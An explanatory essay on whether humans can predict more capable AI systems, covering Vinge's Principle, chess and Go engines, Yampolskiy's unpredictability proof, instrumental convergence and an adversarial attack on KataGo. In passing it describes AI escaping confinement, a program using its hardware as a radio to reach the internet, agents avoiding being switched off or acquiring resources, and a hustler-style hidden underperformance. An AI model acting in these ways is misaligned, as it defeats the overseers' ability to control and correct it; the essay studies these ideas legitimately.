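# Can people predict a system smarter than themselves?

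## What there is to predict, and why the question arises

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that people may know a good deal about a machine less capable than themselves but cannot predict what a more capable one will do, because anyone who could would already be as capable. If that is right, people can learn how far machine intelligence will go only by keeping pace with it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form. In an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he said that Mark Twain, brought by time machine to the twenty-first century, would understand it within a day or two, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge expected a world with superhuman intelligence to be as unintelligible to people as ours is to a goldfish. A friend of his in robotics accepted everything except this last step. The friend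 said the new world would make sense to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", which he intended to do.

Whether the claim holds depends a great deal on what one is trying to predict.

### Four targets of prediction

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers develop. The project describes version 18 as stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware. On the fastest machines, it can search more than 500 million positions a second.

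A spectator at a Stockfish game can try to name the engine's next move. This is action prediction, or predicting which move, answer or step a system will produce in a given situation. A decent club player will often get the obvious recaptures right and miss the moves that decide the game. A spectator who got every move right could play those moves and be as strong as Stockfish. This is the reasoning behind what AI theorists call Vinge's Principle.

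The same spectator can predict that Stockfish will win. Outcome prediction means saying what a system's actions will bring about without naming the actions. If Stockfish's opponent is human, a beginner who has just learnt the rules can do this as well as a grandmaster. Outcomes are harder to predict when the two sides are close in strength, even if both would beat any human. The Stockfish project reports that version 19, released in 2026, gains up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of strength in chess. The scale converts a rating difference d into an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a point. For d = 44 this gives about 0.56, so somebody betting on version 19 in a single game against version 18 has only a slight edge.

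Thirdly, one can estimate the program's level of ability. A capability forecast is an estimate of which tasks a present or future system will be able to do, and how reliably. For a program that already exists, this is largely measurement. The testing group CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4103, give or take 12 points, on a list built from 808,907 games between 562 programs. The list is for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order, and its ratings compare programs with each other, not with people. For a program that does not exist yet, a forecaster has to extrapolate. Version 18 had gained up to 46 points over version 17, and anyone who assumed that the next version would improve by about as much would have come very close, even without knowing that the developers would drop one of the program's two neural networks and give the other new information about pairs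 of pawns.

We still have to predict how the system will behave in situations nobody has tested. A rating is an average over ordinary games and may not reveal specific weaknesses. Before version 18, Stockfish was noticeably worse at judging fortresses, positions in which the side with fewer pieces sets up a defence that the other side cannot break. The developers also fixed a rare fault that involved a repetition, an en passant capture and a pinned piece in combination. No one could have identified these weaknesses from the rating. Sometimes, though, a developer can decide in advance what the program will do. Since version 19, Stockfish checks positions and commands more strictly, and if it receives an invalid one, it reports an error and shuts down.

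The difference between how able a system is and where it will fail matters well beyond chess. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes making the prediction of AI systems a separate research field, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that have the same average performance, 62.5%. One of them does worse as the road becomes more winding, so passengers can use a simple one-variable formula to predict how a trip is likely to go before they set out. For two others, the formula has to include both bends and fog. The last two fail in no pattern that such a formula would capture. A buyer who knew only the average would consider the six cars equally good, even though they would not be equally good for a drive into the mountains.

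### What counts as a prediction

A prediction can be a definite statement, such as "the knight goes to f3", which any other move would prove wrong. Vinge's Principle concerns predictions of this kind, but most useful predictions are weaker.

One weaker kind of prediction is a probability. A forecaster is calibrated if their probabilities match frequencies, so that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* shows this with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to the lecture *Chess and Informatics*. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each a 5% chance. Exactly one of them will occur, so the observer is certain to be calibrated, even with no idea which moves are good.

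Statisticians distinguish informed forecasters from uninformed ones with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. A common version is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The observer who gives every move 5% gets a penalty of ln 20, or about 3.0, each time. Someone who gave 50% to the move that Deep Blue played would get 0.69, and someone who was certain and right would get 0. Chance limits how low the average penalty can go, however. In an example from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, and even a forecaster who knows this exactly gets an average penalty of 0.61 per toss. More intelligence would not lower that figure, so some unpredictability does not depend on who is smarter.

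A prediction can also be a bound, a statement of what a system will not do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI theory, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it will not knock the board over. The novice is confident because of what the program is connected to, so the prediction would hold even if the program got better at chess. For someone deciding whether to let a system run, such a bound may be more useful than a good guess at its next step. But the bound is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it, and a chess program with a robot arm would need a different one.

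### What the predictor has to work with

A pattern that looks like noise to one observer may be plain to another who has more data or a faster computer. For this reason *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability relative to a budget. In simplified notation,

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)],

where p̂ is a predictor, v is the result that in fact occurs, S is the penalty from a proper scoring rule and E is the average over the cases of interest. The minimum runs over all the predictors that a given budget of time, memory, computing power and data allows. Q is thus the penalty that the best affordable predictor still has to pay. It has no fixed value for a system taken alone, so "can people predict it?" is an incomplete question until someone says which people, and with what.

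Past behaviour is usually the easiest evidence to use. A record of a system's successes and failures may be enough to forecast the next one, even without knowing how the system works. If a car has done badly on winding roads, for example, its driver can expect it to do badly on the next one without knowing why.

A second resource is the program itself. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations by hand and so arrive at its exact moves. In principle a person could, which suggests that the obstacle is speed more than understanding. But a person who worked through one position every second, day and night, would need almost sixteen years to repeat what Stockfish can do in one second on the fastest hardware. Arbital's statement of the principle allows for this, since it says only that the designer of a superhuman chess program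 gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid".

Predicting a chess engine's move is easy with the help of a computer. Anyone can download a second copy of Stockfish, and if it runs on a single processor thread with the same settings and the same amount of search, it will pick the same move as the first. The person then knows the move in advance but may have no idea why it is good. People can disagree about whether the person has predicted anything or has only read out a machine's prediction, and much of the disagreement about predicting smarter systems is about cases like this one.

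Judging an answer after seeing it is easier than predicting whether it will be right, but it requires letting the system run first. The hardest system to predict is one that does not exist yet. It has no record and no program to inspect or copy, so the forecaster must reason from its predecessors or from general principles. The people who first raised the question were thinking about such systems.

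### From Good's machine to Vinge's wall

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain large artificial neural circuits, and he thought a theory of the human brain would explain part of its behaviour. But he did not try to predict how machines would design the later ones, asking, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one before 2000, which did not happen.

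Vinge met the same difficulty as a writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in 1966, is about a chimpanzee whom surgeons have given human-level intelligence and a link to a vast database. The obvious sequel would have followed the first human with amplified intelligence, but Vinge never wrote it. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reproduces his account of trying something similar. John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, sent that story back with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that an author should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

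In 1982, on a panel at an AI conference, Vernor Vinge named the point beyond which extrapolation fails the "singularity", by analogy with a black hole, from which an observer can obtain only a few kinds of information. He made the full argument eleven years later in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He wrote that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future. He said he could offer only analogies for what would follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

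Yet the essay makes many predictions. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that competition between states and companies would defeat any attempt to forbid it. He also argued that confinement would fail, since a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would sooner or later find a way out, though he did not say how. These are forecasts about abilities and outcomes, while the wall, as he described it, mainly hides the new minds' particular thoughts and actions and the character of the world they would make. The essay does not explain why people could predict the former but not the latter. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, Good included, to comment on Vinge's concept. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* presents the thirteen comments he received, along with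 Vinge's response and a two-week open debate from September 1998.

### Why the question is practical now

AI systems of late 2026 do better than most or all people at some tasks and worse at others, and it is hard to guess which tasks are which. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Noam Brown, one of the company's researchers, claimed that the model surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found the same model poor at working out what its users want. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. The best five were almost always right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and small variations. UA.News's *AI agents failed more than a third of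 everyday task attempts* reports a test on everyday jobs involving emails, calendars and receipts, in which the top-scoring model succeeded three times out of three on fewer than half of the tasks. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, uses the phrase "Jagged AGI" for a system that matches human experts at many kinds of computer work but falls well behind them in places. One of his examples is a 182-page research paper that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 produced with less than an hour of his time, and whose results no one has fully checked. Anyone who hands work to such a system is predicting how it will perform, often on a task that they could not do as well themselves.

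Those who follow Vinge most closely answer that only an equally intelligent mind can predict another, so people could predict smarter machines only by becoming as intelligent as they are. Others reply that people can predict results even when they cannot predict actions, as a beginner knows Stockfish will win without knowing how. A third group holds that human understanding has no limit, and expects that people with enough time and good enough tools could follow anything a machine can think.

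## The view that only an equal mind can predict

Vinge supported his idea of a wall with analogies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, made the argument that turned it into a principle. He argued about Deep Blue, as was argued earlier about Stockfish, that anyone who could foresee the program's every move could play as well as it did. Vinge's Principle, as Arbital states it, extends this point from chess to every domain too complicated for perfect play, holding that a less intelligent agent there cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

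The principle means that anyone who builds such a system, including an AI that designs its own successor, has to approve the design without knowing what the new system will observe, what state it will be in or what it will do. The builder can at most establish something general, such as that the system will never take a certain kind of action, whatever it observes.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) turned the same reasoning into a formal proof. He also thinks developers already face this unpredictability. The makers of Deep Blue, of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and of the game-playing program AlphaZero did not know what their systems would decide at each turn, and could predict only that the systems would try to win. Theorists use the term Vingean uncertainty for cases like these, where the next action is uncertain but the result is fairly sure.

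### Options that nobody thought of

In chess, even a beginner can list every legal move, so a surprising move is still one the beginner could have named. Outside games, such a list usually doesn't exist. In Arbital's entry on the subject, Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. In the weaker form, the agent finds an option that people had missed but would understand once they saw it. In the strong form, the agent knows facts that people do not, and they would not recognize its strategy as a solution even if they saw it in advance.

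Yudkowsky gives the example of an eleventh-century household that wants to keep cool. The household might not have thought of running river water over nearby surfaces, but they would understand why it would work. They would not understand a drawing of an air conditioner, because they do not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure or that electricity can drive a compressor. They would have to watch the machine run, or hear a long explanation, before they believed it cooled anything.

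Superior intelligence is only one source of this difficulty. A program that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them constantly if it searches possibilities they find hard to think about. Superior intelligence also doesn't always produce the difficulty. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because people can play that game perfectly too. Yudkowsky adds a qualification that seems far-fetched. If the tic-tac-toe program could use its own transistors as a radio transmitter, it might get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The game is simple, but the program runs on a physical machine in a world whose possibilities nobody has fully listed.

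### Move 37

The best-known surprise by a machine came on 10 March 2016 in Seoul, when AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, played the second of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo played the game's 37th move, which shocked the commentators. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, recalls that they afterwards used words like "beautiful" and "creative". Lee spent fifteen minutes on his reply. Google Arts & Culture quotes a verdict that the move "goes against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced human would have played it. AlphaGo's makers had not foreseen its choices either. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, one of them said, "We have no idea what moves it will come up with", and added that its moves were much better than its creators could find as Go players.

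AlphaGo won the game, but experts disagreed about why. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* calls move 37 pivotal. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) includes comments made that day by two professionals of the highest rank. Michael Redmond praised the beauty of AlphaGo's opening and called the game innovative. Yoo Changhyuk attributed the defeat to Lee, who had played safe and then made endgame mistakes when short of time.

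Google reported that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. This number is an estimate of what human players would do, though people often repeat it as a measure of the move's brilliance. AlphaGo had a basis for the estimate because its developers had first trained it on thousands of expert games. They then had it play against versions of itself, and it chose its moves with the help of a second neural network that predicts the winner. So AlphaGo could rate a move as very unlikely for a human and still play it.

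Someone who used the human odds to forecast AlphaGo would have done badly on this move. Under the logarithmic penalty described earlier, giving the move a probability of 1 in 10,000 results in a penalty of ln 10,000, or about 9.2. A person who knew nothing about Go and spread their probability evenly over the board's 361 points would have received a penalty of only ln 361, or about 5.9. Knowing how experts play made the forecast worse for this move, but that doesn't mean it would over a whole game, in which many moves are routine.

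Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which Google also gave odds of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo responded with a mistake and lost the game. Lee still lost the match 4–1, so an unforeseen move is poor evidence that the player who made it is the smarter one.

Move 37 is also an example of the weaker kind of uncontainability. Everyone watching knew the rules and could see the empty point on the board, and Go players have studied the move ever since. None of them had to learn a new fact about the world to appreciate it.

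### The proof, premise by premise

Yampolskiy tries to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. He assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. The proof runs as follows, with the unstated steps filled in.

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
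3. Whoever can predict a system's decisions can make the same decisions.
4. Whoever can make the same decisions as a system is as smart as that system.
5. That person is then as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the definition is harmless as long as "smarter" has a clear meaning. But it needs the restriction that Arbital includes in Vinge's Principle, since nobody can be better than perfect at tic-tac-toe. Yampolskiy (2020) accepts this for simple programs. In *On Controllability of AI*, he says that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and he calls the program fully controllable and explainable.

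The meaning of "accurately" in the second premise matters more. If it means "every decision, exactly", the proof shows only that no person could get every decision right. Someone could still predict all but one decision in a million. If it means "usually", the next step fails, because someone who usually predicts a system's decisions can only usually make the same ones. Yampolskiy's phrase "precisely and consistently" shows that he means the first.

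The third premise, that a predictor can copy, is true only if the prediction comes in time, and calculation by hand is far too slow for that. The reader who raised the case of hand calculation with Arbital argued that if intelligence means what a mind could eventually work out, Deep Blue is only faster than a person, not more intelligent, and that if intelligence means speed, Vinge's Principle is about deadlines. Under either definition, the proof leaves slow prediction possible. Slow prediction is of little use against a system that acts in seconds, but it could matter a great deal to investigators with a year to reconstruct one decision.

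The step from equal decisions to equal intelligence is the easiest to attack. A chess cheat who gets an engine's moves through an earpiece plays the same moves as the engine, but nobody thinks he is as smart as the engine. Arbital addresses this by requiring that the person find the moves unaided. That condition makes the premise plausible, at least if one judges intelligence by the quality of decisions. But the proof then doesn't apply to people with computers, who are the people likely to be making the predictions.

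A narrower version of the view is true. In a domain where perfect play is out of reach, nobody can foresee every choice of a system that makes better choices than they do, at least not without help and in time to act on the prediction. This is worth knowing, though it is almost true by definition.

### How much prediction is left

Yampolskiy writes that unpredictability does not rule out "better-than-random statistical analysis" and only limits how well such analysis can work. People may still be able to predict a lot within that limit.

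A forecaster who foresees each of an engine's moves with probability 0.95, independently of the others, has about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of foreseeing all 40 moves the engine makes in a game. On average, the forecaster misses two. To have an even chance of foreseeing all 40, they would need to be right 98.3% of the time. So a very good forecaster will fail the test of exact prediction in most games.

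The same forecaster may also be a much weaker player than the engine. If they played the moves they predicted, they would choose a different move from the engine about twice a game, and one bad move can be enough to lose. Their predictions may also become less accurate after the first miss, because the game would then be in a position the engine would have avoided, and their success rate was measured on the engine's own games.

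Treating the misses as independent is a simplification, since they are likely to cluster in difficult positions. Suppose the forecaster gets every move right in half the games, which are quiet, and 90% of moves right in the other half, which are difficult. Their overall rate is still 95%. They now predict every move in about 51% of games, but almost all of these are quiet ones. In the difficult games, which a spectator would most like to predict, they get all 40 moves right only about once in 68 games. A forecaster with a high average can therefore still predict poorly where it matters. For smarter systems, this is a more realistic worry than the total inability to predict that the proof may seem to suggest.

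Yampolskiy also proposes measuring the degree of unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an event changes an observer's beliefs. He suggests as a rule of thumb that this surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between observer and system. He does not derive this rule, and the cases above count against it. Even the most intelligent system imaginable would cause no surprise at tic-tac-toe, and a program less capable than its observers can surprise them repeatedly.

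### Equals surprise each other too

The Deep Blue argument shows that a perfect predictor must play at least as well as the machine, but not that an equally good player could predict it. Evenly matched chess players often surprise each other, which suggests that equal skill isn't enough.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that an intelligent system cannot predict even itself. They consider a method for telling whether a system's behaviour will stay within some set of acceptable results, and they assume the method would have to be simpler than the system. If such a method existed, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and learn the outcome of its own deliberation before deliberating. They say that no intelligent system can know this outcome in advance with certainty, because the only way to reach it is to weigh the reasons, and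 they conclude that the method cannot exist.

If Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, people could not predict the machines even by becoming as intelligent as they are, and Vinge's friend, who meant to keep pace with them, would fail too. But the argument depends heavily on certainty. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that they have no proof from first principles that certain self-prediction is impossible, and that they rely on the idea being intuitive. A coarse prediction also does not always require full deliberation. A cook who has not yet decided between pasta and ratatouille already knows, as surely as people know most things, that she will not poison her guests. They would answer that further thought might always overturn such a judgement, which is a good reply to someone who claims certainty but a weak one to someone who claims 99.9% confidence.

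They also concede that an outside observer who knew a person's brain in enough detail could in principle predict what that person will choose for dinner, though the prediction would take far more computing than the choice itself. An observer with more time and computing power is therefore better placed to predict the choice than an equal mind is.

### From unforeseen moves to unknown ability

Even if nobody can foresee exactly what a smarter machine will do, people might still be able to foresee how far machine intelligence will go. To infer that they can't, one must also assume that people can learn a system's ability only by producing its actions themselves.

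The history of AlphaGo partly supports this premise, because people who could not follow the program's play also misjudged its strength. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts still thought Lee Sedol might beat it in March. AlphaGo won that match 4–1, and Google wrote afterwards that the result had surprised everyone, including Google.

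But they discovered their error by counting wins, which takes no skill at Go. Yudkowsky had described the general case eight years earlier in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He knew too little chess to guess Garry Kasparov's moves any differently from those of a lesser grandmaster, but he could still believe that Kasparov was the stronger player, and a match could prove that belief wrong. The premise is therefore false for systems that already exist and that people can test.

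A more careful version of this view, that only an equal can measure the top of a system's ability, is harder to dismiss. Under the Elo formula given earlier, winning four games out of five corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, though five games are far too few for a firm estimate. Winning all five corresponds to no finite lead, so the match with Fan Hui showed that AlphaGo was well above him but not how far. Any test that a system passes completely has the same defect. To find the top of a system's ability, testers need an opponent that sometimes beats it or a task that it sometimes fails. The opponent can be another program, which is how chess engines far beyond any human still get meaningful ratings. The task can come from someone who could not do it, as long as they can tell whether the system has succeeded.

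None of this helps much with systems that do not exist yet, which is where the premise is strongest. A rating describes play under fixed, known rules, whereas the question of how far machine intelligence will go is about what machines will achieve in a world whose rules people only partly know. If the eleventh-century household had concluded from every cooling method it knew that no house could be cooler than the river, it would have reasoned correctly and still been wrong. An upper bound on ability is a claim about all possible means, including undiscovered ones. Such a claim is unsafe in a rich domain, meaning one with too many possibilities to search and mechanics too poorly understood to exclude much.

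Yampolskiy quotes two arguments for this view. The first is that human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and people have often been surprised by the ways others found to exploit it, so we probably cannot say with confidence what a clever manipulator could not do. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have set limits on what the twentieth would do, and it is not obvious why ours should be the first age to know the real rules.

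But some rules are very well established. Chemists know enough to say that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some futures, and thought it ridiculous to say that people could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, commenting on Vinge, predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics sets the upper limit in that forecast, but such limits are very high, and most of what people want to know about machine ability lies between what systems have already done and what physics forbids. A bank, for example, cannot use the speed of light to predict whether a future system will be able to break into its accounts.

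The defence is therefore a good reason to distrust claims that machines will never do something. It doesn't undermine lower bounds on what a system can do, since a system that has done something once can do it, and people can still give probabilities. It also doesn't show that intelligence is what the predictors lacked. People in the tenth and twentieth centuries had the same kind of brain but had learned different things. Someone as clever as the inventor of the air conditioner, but with an eleventh-century education, would have been just as puzzled by the drawing.

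*On Controllability of AI* quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms and the admission "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy's proof is of the first type, within the limits set out above. The claim that nobody can know how far machines will go is of the second type, because it has no such proof. It is also open to Yudkowsky's objection to people who declare safe AI impossible, which is that they are generalising about every method anyone will ever think of, and a single counterexample would refute them.

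Yampolskiy is more interested in safety than in forecasting. He concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer. In the later paper, he argues that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. His proof alone does not establish that complete safety is impossible, because a system can make moves that nobody foresees and still be unable to do harm, like Stockfish running on an ordinary computer. His conclusion also needs the claim about upper bounds, that in the real world nobody can be sure they have thought of everything the system might do.

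## The view that results can be predicted without the actions

Many people who accept Vinge's Principle still expect to predict the results a smarter machine will achieve, even though they cannot predict its actions. According to LessWrong's entry on Vingean uncertainty, as a program becomes more capable, people should become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. The result of a game depends entirely on its moves, so it is not obvious how anyone could predict the result more confidently than the moves.

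### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment on LessWrong illustrates this. An amateur chess player faces Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, writes down a probability for every legal move. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Her predictions for each turn are therefore the same for both opponents, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

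Her predictions are consistent, as a simpler case shows. Suppose her opponent has two plausible moves, one winning and one losing, and she can't tell which is which, so she gives each a 50% chance of being played. Deep Blue can calculate which move wins and will play it, while RandomBlue will pick one at random. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both, but she is sure that Deep Blue will win and gives RandomBlue only an even chance. If a game contains ten such choices and one mistake is enough to lose, RandomBlue will choose correctly every time in about one game in 1,024.

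In symbols, her probability that the opponent wins is

P(win) = Σ P(m) × P(win | m),

where the sum runs over the possible moves m. The first factor, the probability of the move, is the same for both opponents. The second is the probability of a win given that the opponent has chosen that move, and here they differ. If Deep Blue chooses a move, that tells her the move is good, so the second factor is 1 whichever move it picks. If RandomBlue chooses the same move, she learns nothing about it, and the factor stays at 0.5. Her list of probabilities leaves out something she knows about Deep Blue, which is how it chooses.

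She expects different results from the two players only because her own ability to calculate is limited. If she could calculate every line of play to the end, she would know which move wins and would give it 100%. RandomBlue, which picks its moves using her probabilities, would then play the winning move too, and she would expect the same result from both. LessWrong attributes the gap to a lack of logical omniscience, meaning a person can know all the rules of chess without knowing everything that follows from them.

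She should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves from Deep Blue and RandomBlue. Deep Blue plays the move it estimates has the best chance of winning, so if it plays a move she thought unlikely, that move is probably better than any she had noticed, and she should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue plays an unlikely move, the move is probably bad, and she can expect to win sooner. The inference about Deep Blue assumes that its estimates are better than hers in that position.

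### Forecasting from past results

A list of Deep Blue's past results would be enough for the amateur to expect a defeat, even without knowing anything about its design. Under the Elo formula given earlier, a rating lead of 400 points means an expected score of 1/1.1, or 0.91, and a lead of 800 means 1/1.01, or 0.99. The ratings come from results alone. After each game the winner gains points and the loser loses points, and the change is larger when the result was less expected.

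The formula can also forecast games between players who have never met. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. If A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, the odds multiply, so A should beat C at odds of 100 to 1. This works only if strength is a single quantity, so that whoever regularly beats a strong player will beat weaker players even more regularly. CCRL needs that assumption to rank 562 chess programs on one list.

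### Goals, values and physical law

One way to predict a system without a record is to ask what it is trying to do, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will do what serves those goals. Dennett contrasted this with predicting from the physics of the parts or from the design, and used a chess computer as one example. Anyone can guess that the computer will take an undefended queen, even though hardly anyone could predict its next move from the currents in its circuits.

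People can use the intentional stance to predict actions as long as they can work out for themselves which action is best. They often can't do this against a much stronger player, so knowing that it will play the best move doesn't help them predict the move. They can still predict that it will achieve its goal.

Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about superintelligence in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He pointed out that this is a very strong claim, because it means we can know nothing about the world beyond that point. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not tell what their efforts would do.

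Bostrom based his own forecast on values. He argued that people will either create the first superintelligences or become them, so they should be able to influence what these minds value. The minds will have technology advanced enough to make the world fit those values, so anyone predicting the long run should ask what the people who build them are likely to want. He thought there might be a fairly small number of plausible answers, each with its own ideal state of the world, and that the world would probably settle into one of those states. If several independent superintelligences competed instead, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable.

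He admitted that a person might know the value and still be unable to compute which arrangement of matter would satisfy it best, or to imagine what living in that world would be like. The argument is weaker in moving from what builders want to what they get. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake, but he did not estimate how likely that is. If it is likely, the builders' wishes are a poor guide to the outcome.

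In the same debate, Michael Nielsen made an argument from physical law that needs neither a record nor a goal. For him, giving different futures different probabilities is enough to count as prediction. Before the American election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good grounds for thinking it very likely. Nielsen added that people can discover new limits without discovering new physics. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Computer science also shows that no ordinary computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, however clever its program. Nielsen was less sure that people could learn much from such reasoning about social, political and economic institutions,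 which they already find hard to forecast.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) make a later argument of the same type, based on chaos theory, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess based on historical averages. Greater intelligence helps little. If an error doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder even for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over a long time. They also say it is still partly an open question how far chaos governs the brain as a whole.

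This limits what a smarter machine can do, which helps people predict it. But it also means that "it will achieve its goals" is a safe forecast only where skill decides the result. Stockfish's skill at chess, for example, would not help it win at roulette. A system that can't forecast events may still be able to steer toward its goal, as a pilot who can't predict the next gust still lands where she meant to by continually correcting her course.

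### When nobody knows the goal

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, because they had built it to. Other systems' goals may be uncertain, and the more capable the system, the more inaccurate a forecast that assumes the wrong goal will be.

One reply is that people can infer a system's goal from its past actions. If a short description fits the results of those actions, an observer can take it as the goal and expect similar results in future. But several goals can fit the same record. A pool hustler, for example, loses small games on purpose until the stakes rise. Until then, his results look like those of a mediocre player doing his best, so a rating or a goal inferred from them would mislead anyone who bets against him.

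Another reply is that some predictions hold for almost any goal, because different goals call for similar means. Theorists call this instrumental convergence. In an example from LessWrong, people find a giant alien machine with pipes made of hard metal, which keeps its shape, and superconducting cables, which carry power efficiently. They could conclude that something intelligent had designed the machine even if they didn't know what it was for. The same reasoning applies before an agent acts. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to win a war will both do better with more energy and materials, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off early. People may therefore be surer of an agent's strategy than of its purpose.

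These forecasts have exceptions, such as an agent whose only goal is to finish a small task and shut down. They are also coarse, since someone can predict that a system will try to get electricity without knowing whether it will buy it or steal it.

### What the goal leaves out

People can know a system's goal, and that it has always achieved it, and still be unable to predict its side effects. A customer whose courier has never been late can predict when the parcel will arrive, but not whether the courier will speed past a school on the way. Chess, unlike most activities, has almost no consequences outside the game, so someone who knows who will win knows most of what matters.

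The customer could count speeding as a result too, and ask for the courier's driving record as well as the delivery times. Or the company could fit the van with a speed limiter, which would give a bound that holds whatever the courier wants. Both remedies work for the side effects that somebody thought of, which is enough for many purposes. But the more detail a forecaster demands about how the result will come about, the closer the forecast gets to action prediction. For example, predicting the van's speed on every street more or less requires predicting its route.

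### How weak players beat a superhuman program

Winning at Go is about as clear a goal as a program can have, and it has no side effects to consider. If people can reliably predict outcomes anywhere, they should be able to do it there. KataGo had learned from tens of millions of games against itself and was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. The best humans need a handicap against it in ordinary play. In 2026 the professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start.

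In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When choosing a move, it could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's reply.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind on points under the rules used for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means KataGo chose moves from its neural network's immediate output and did not look ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all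 of the next 1,000 games.

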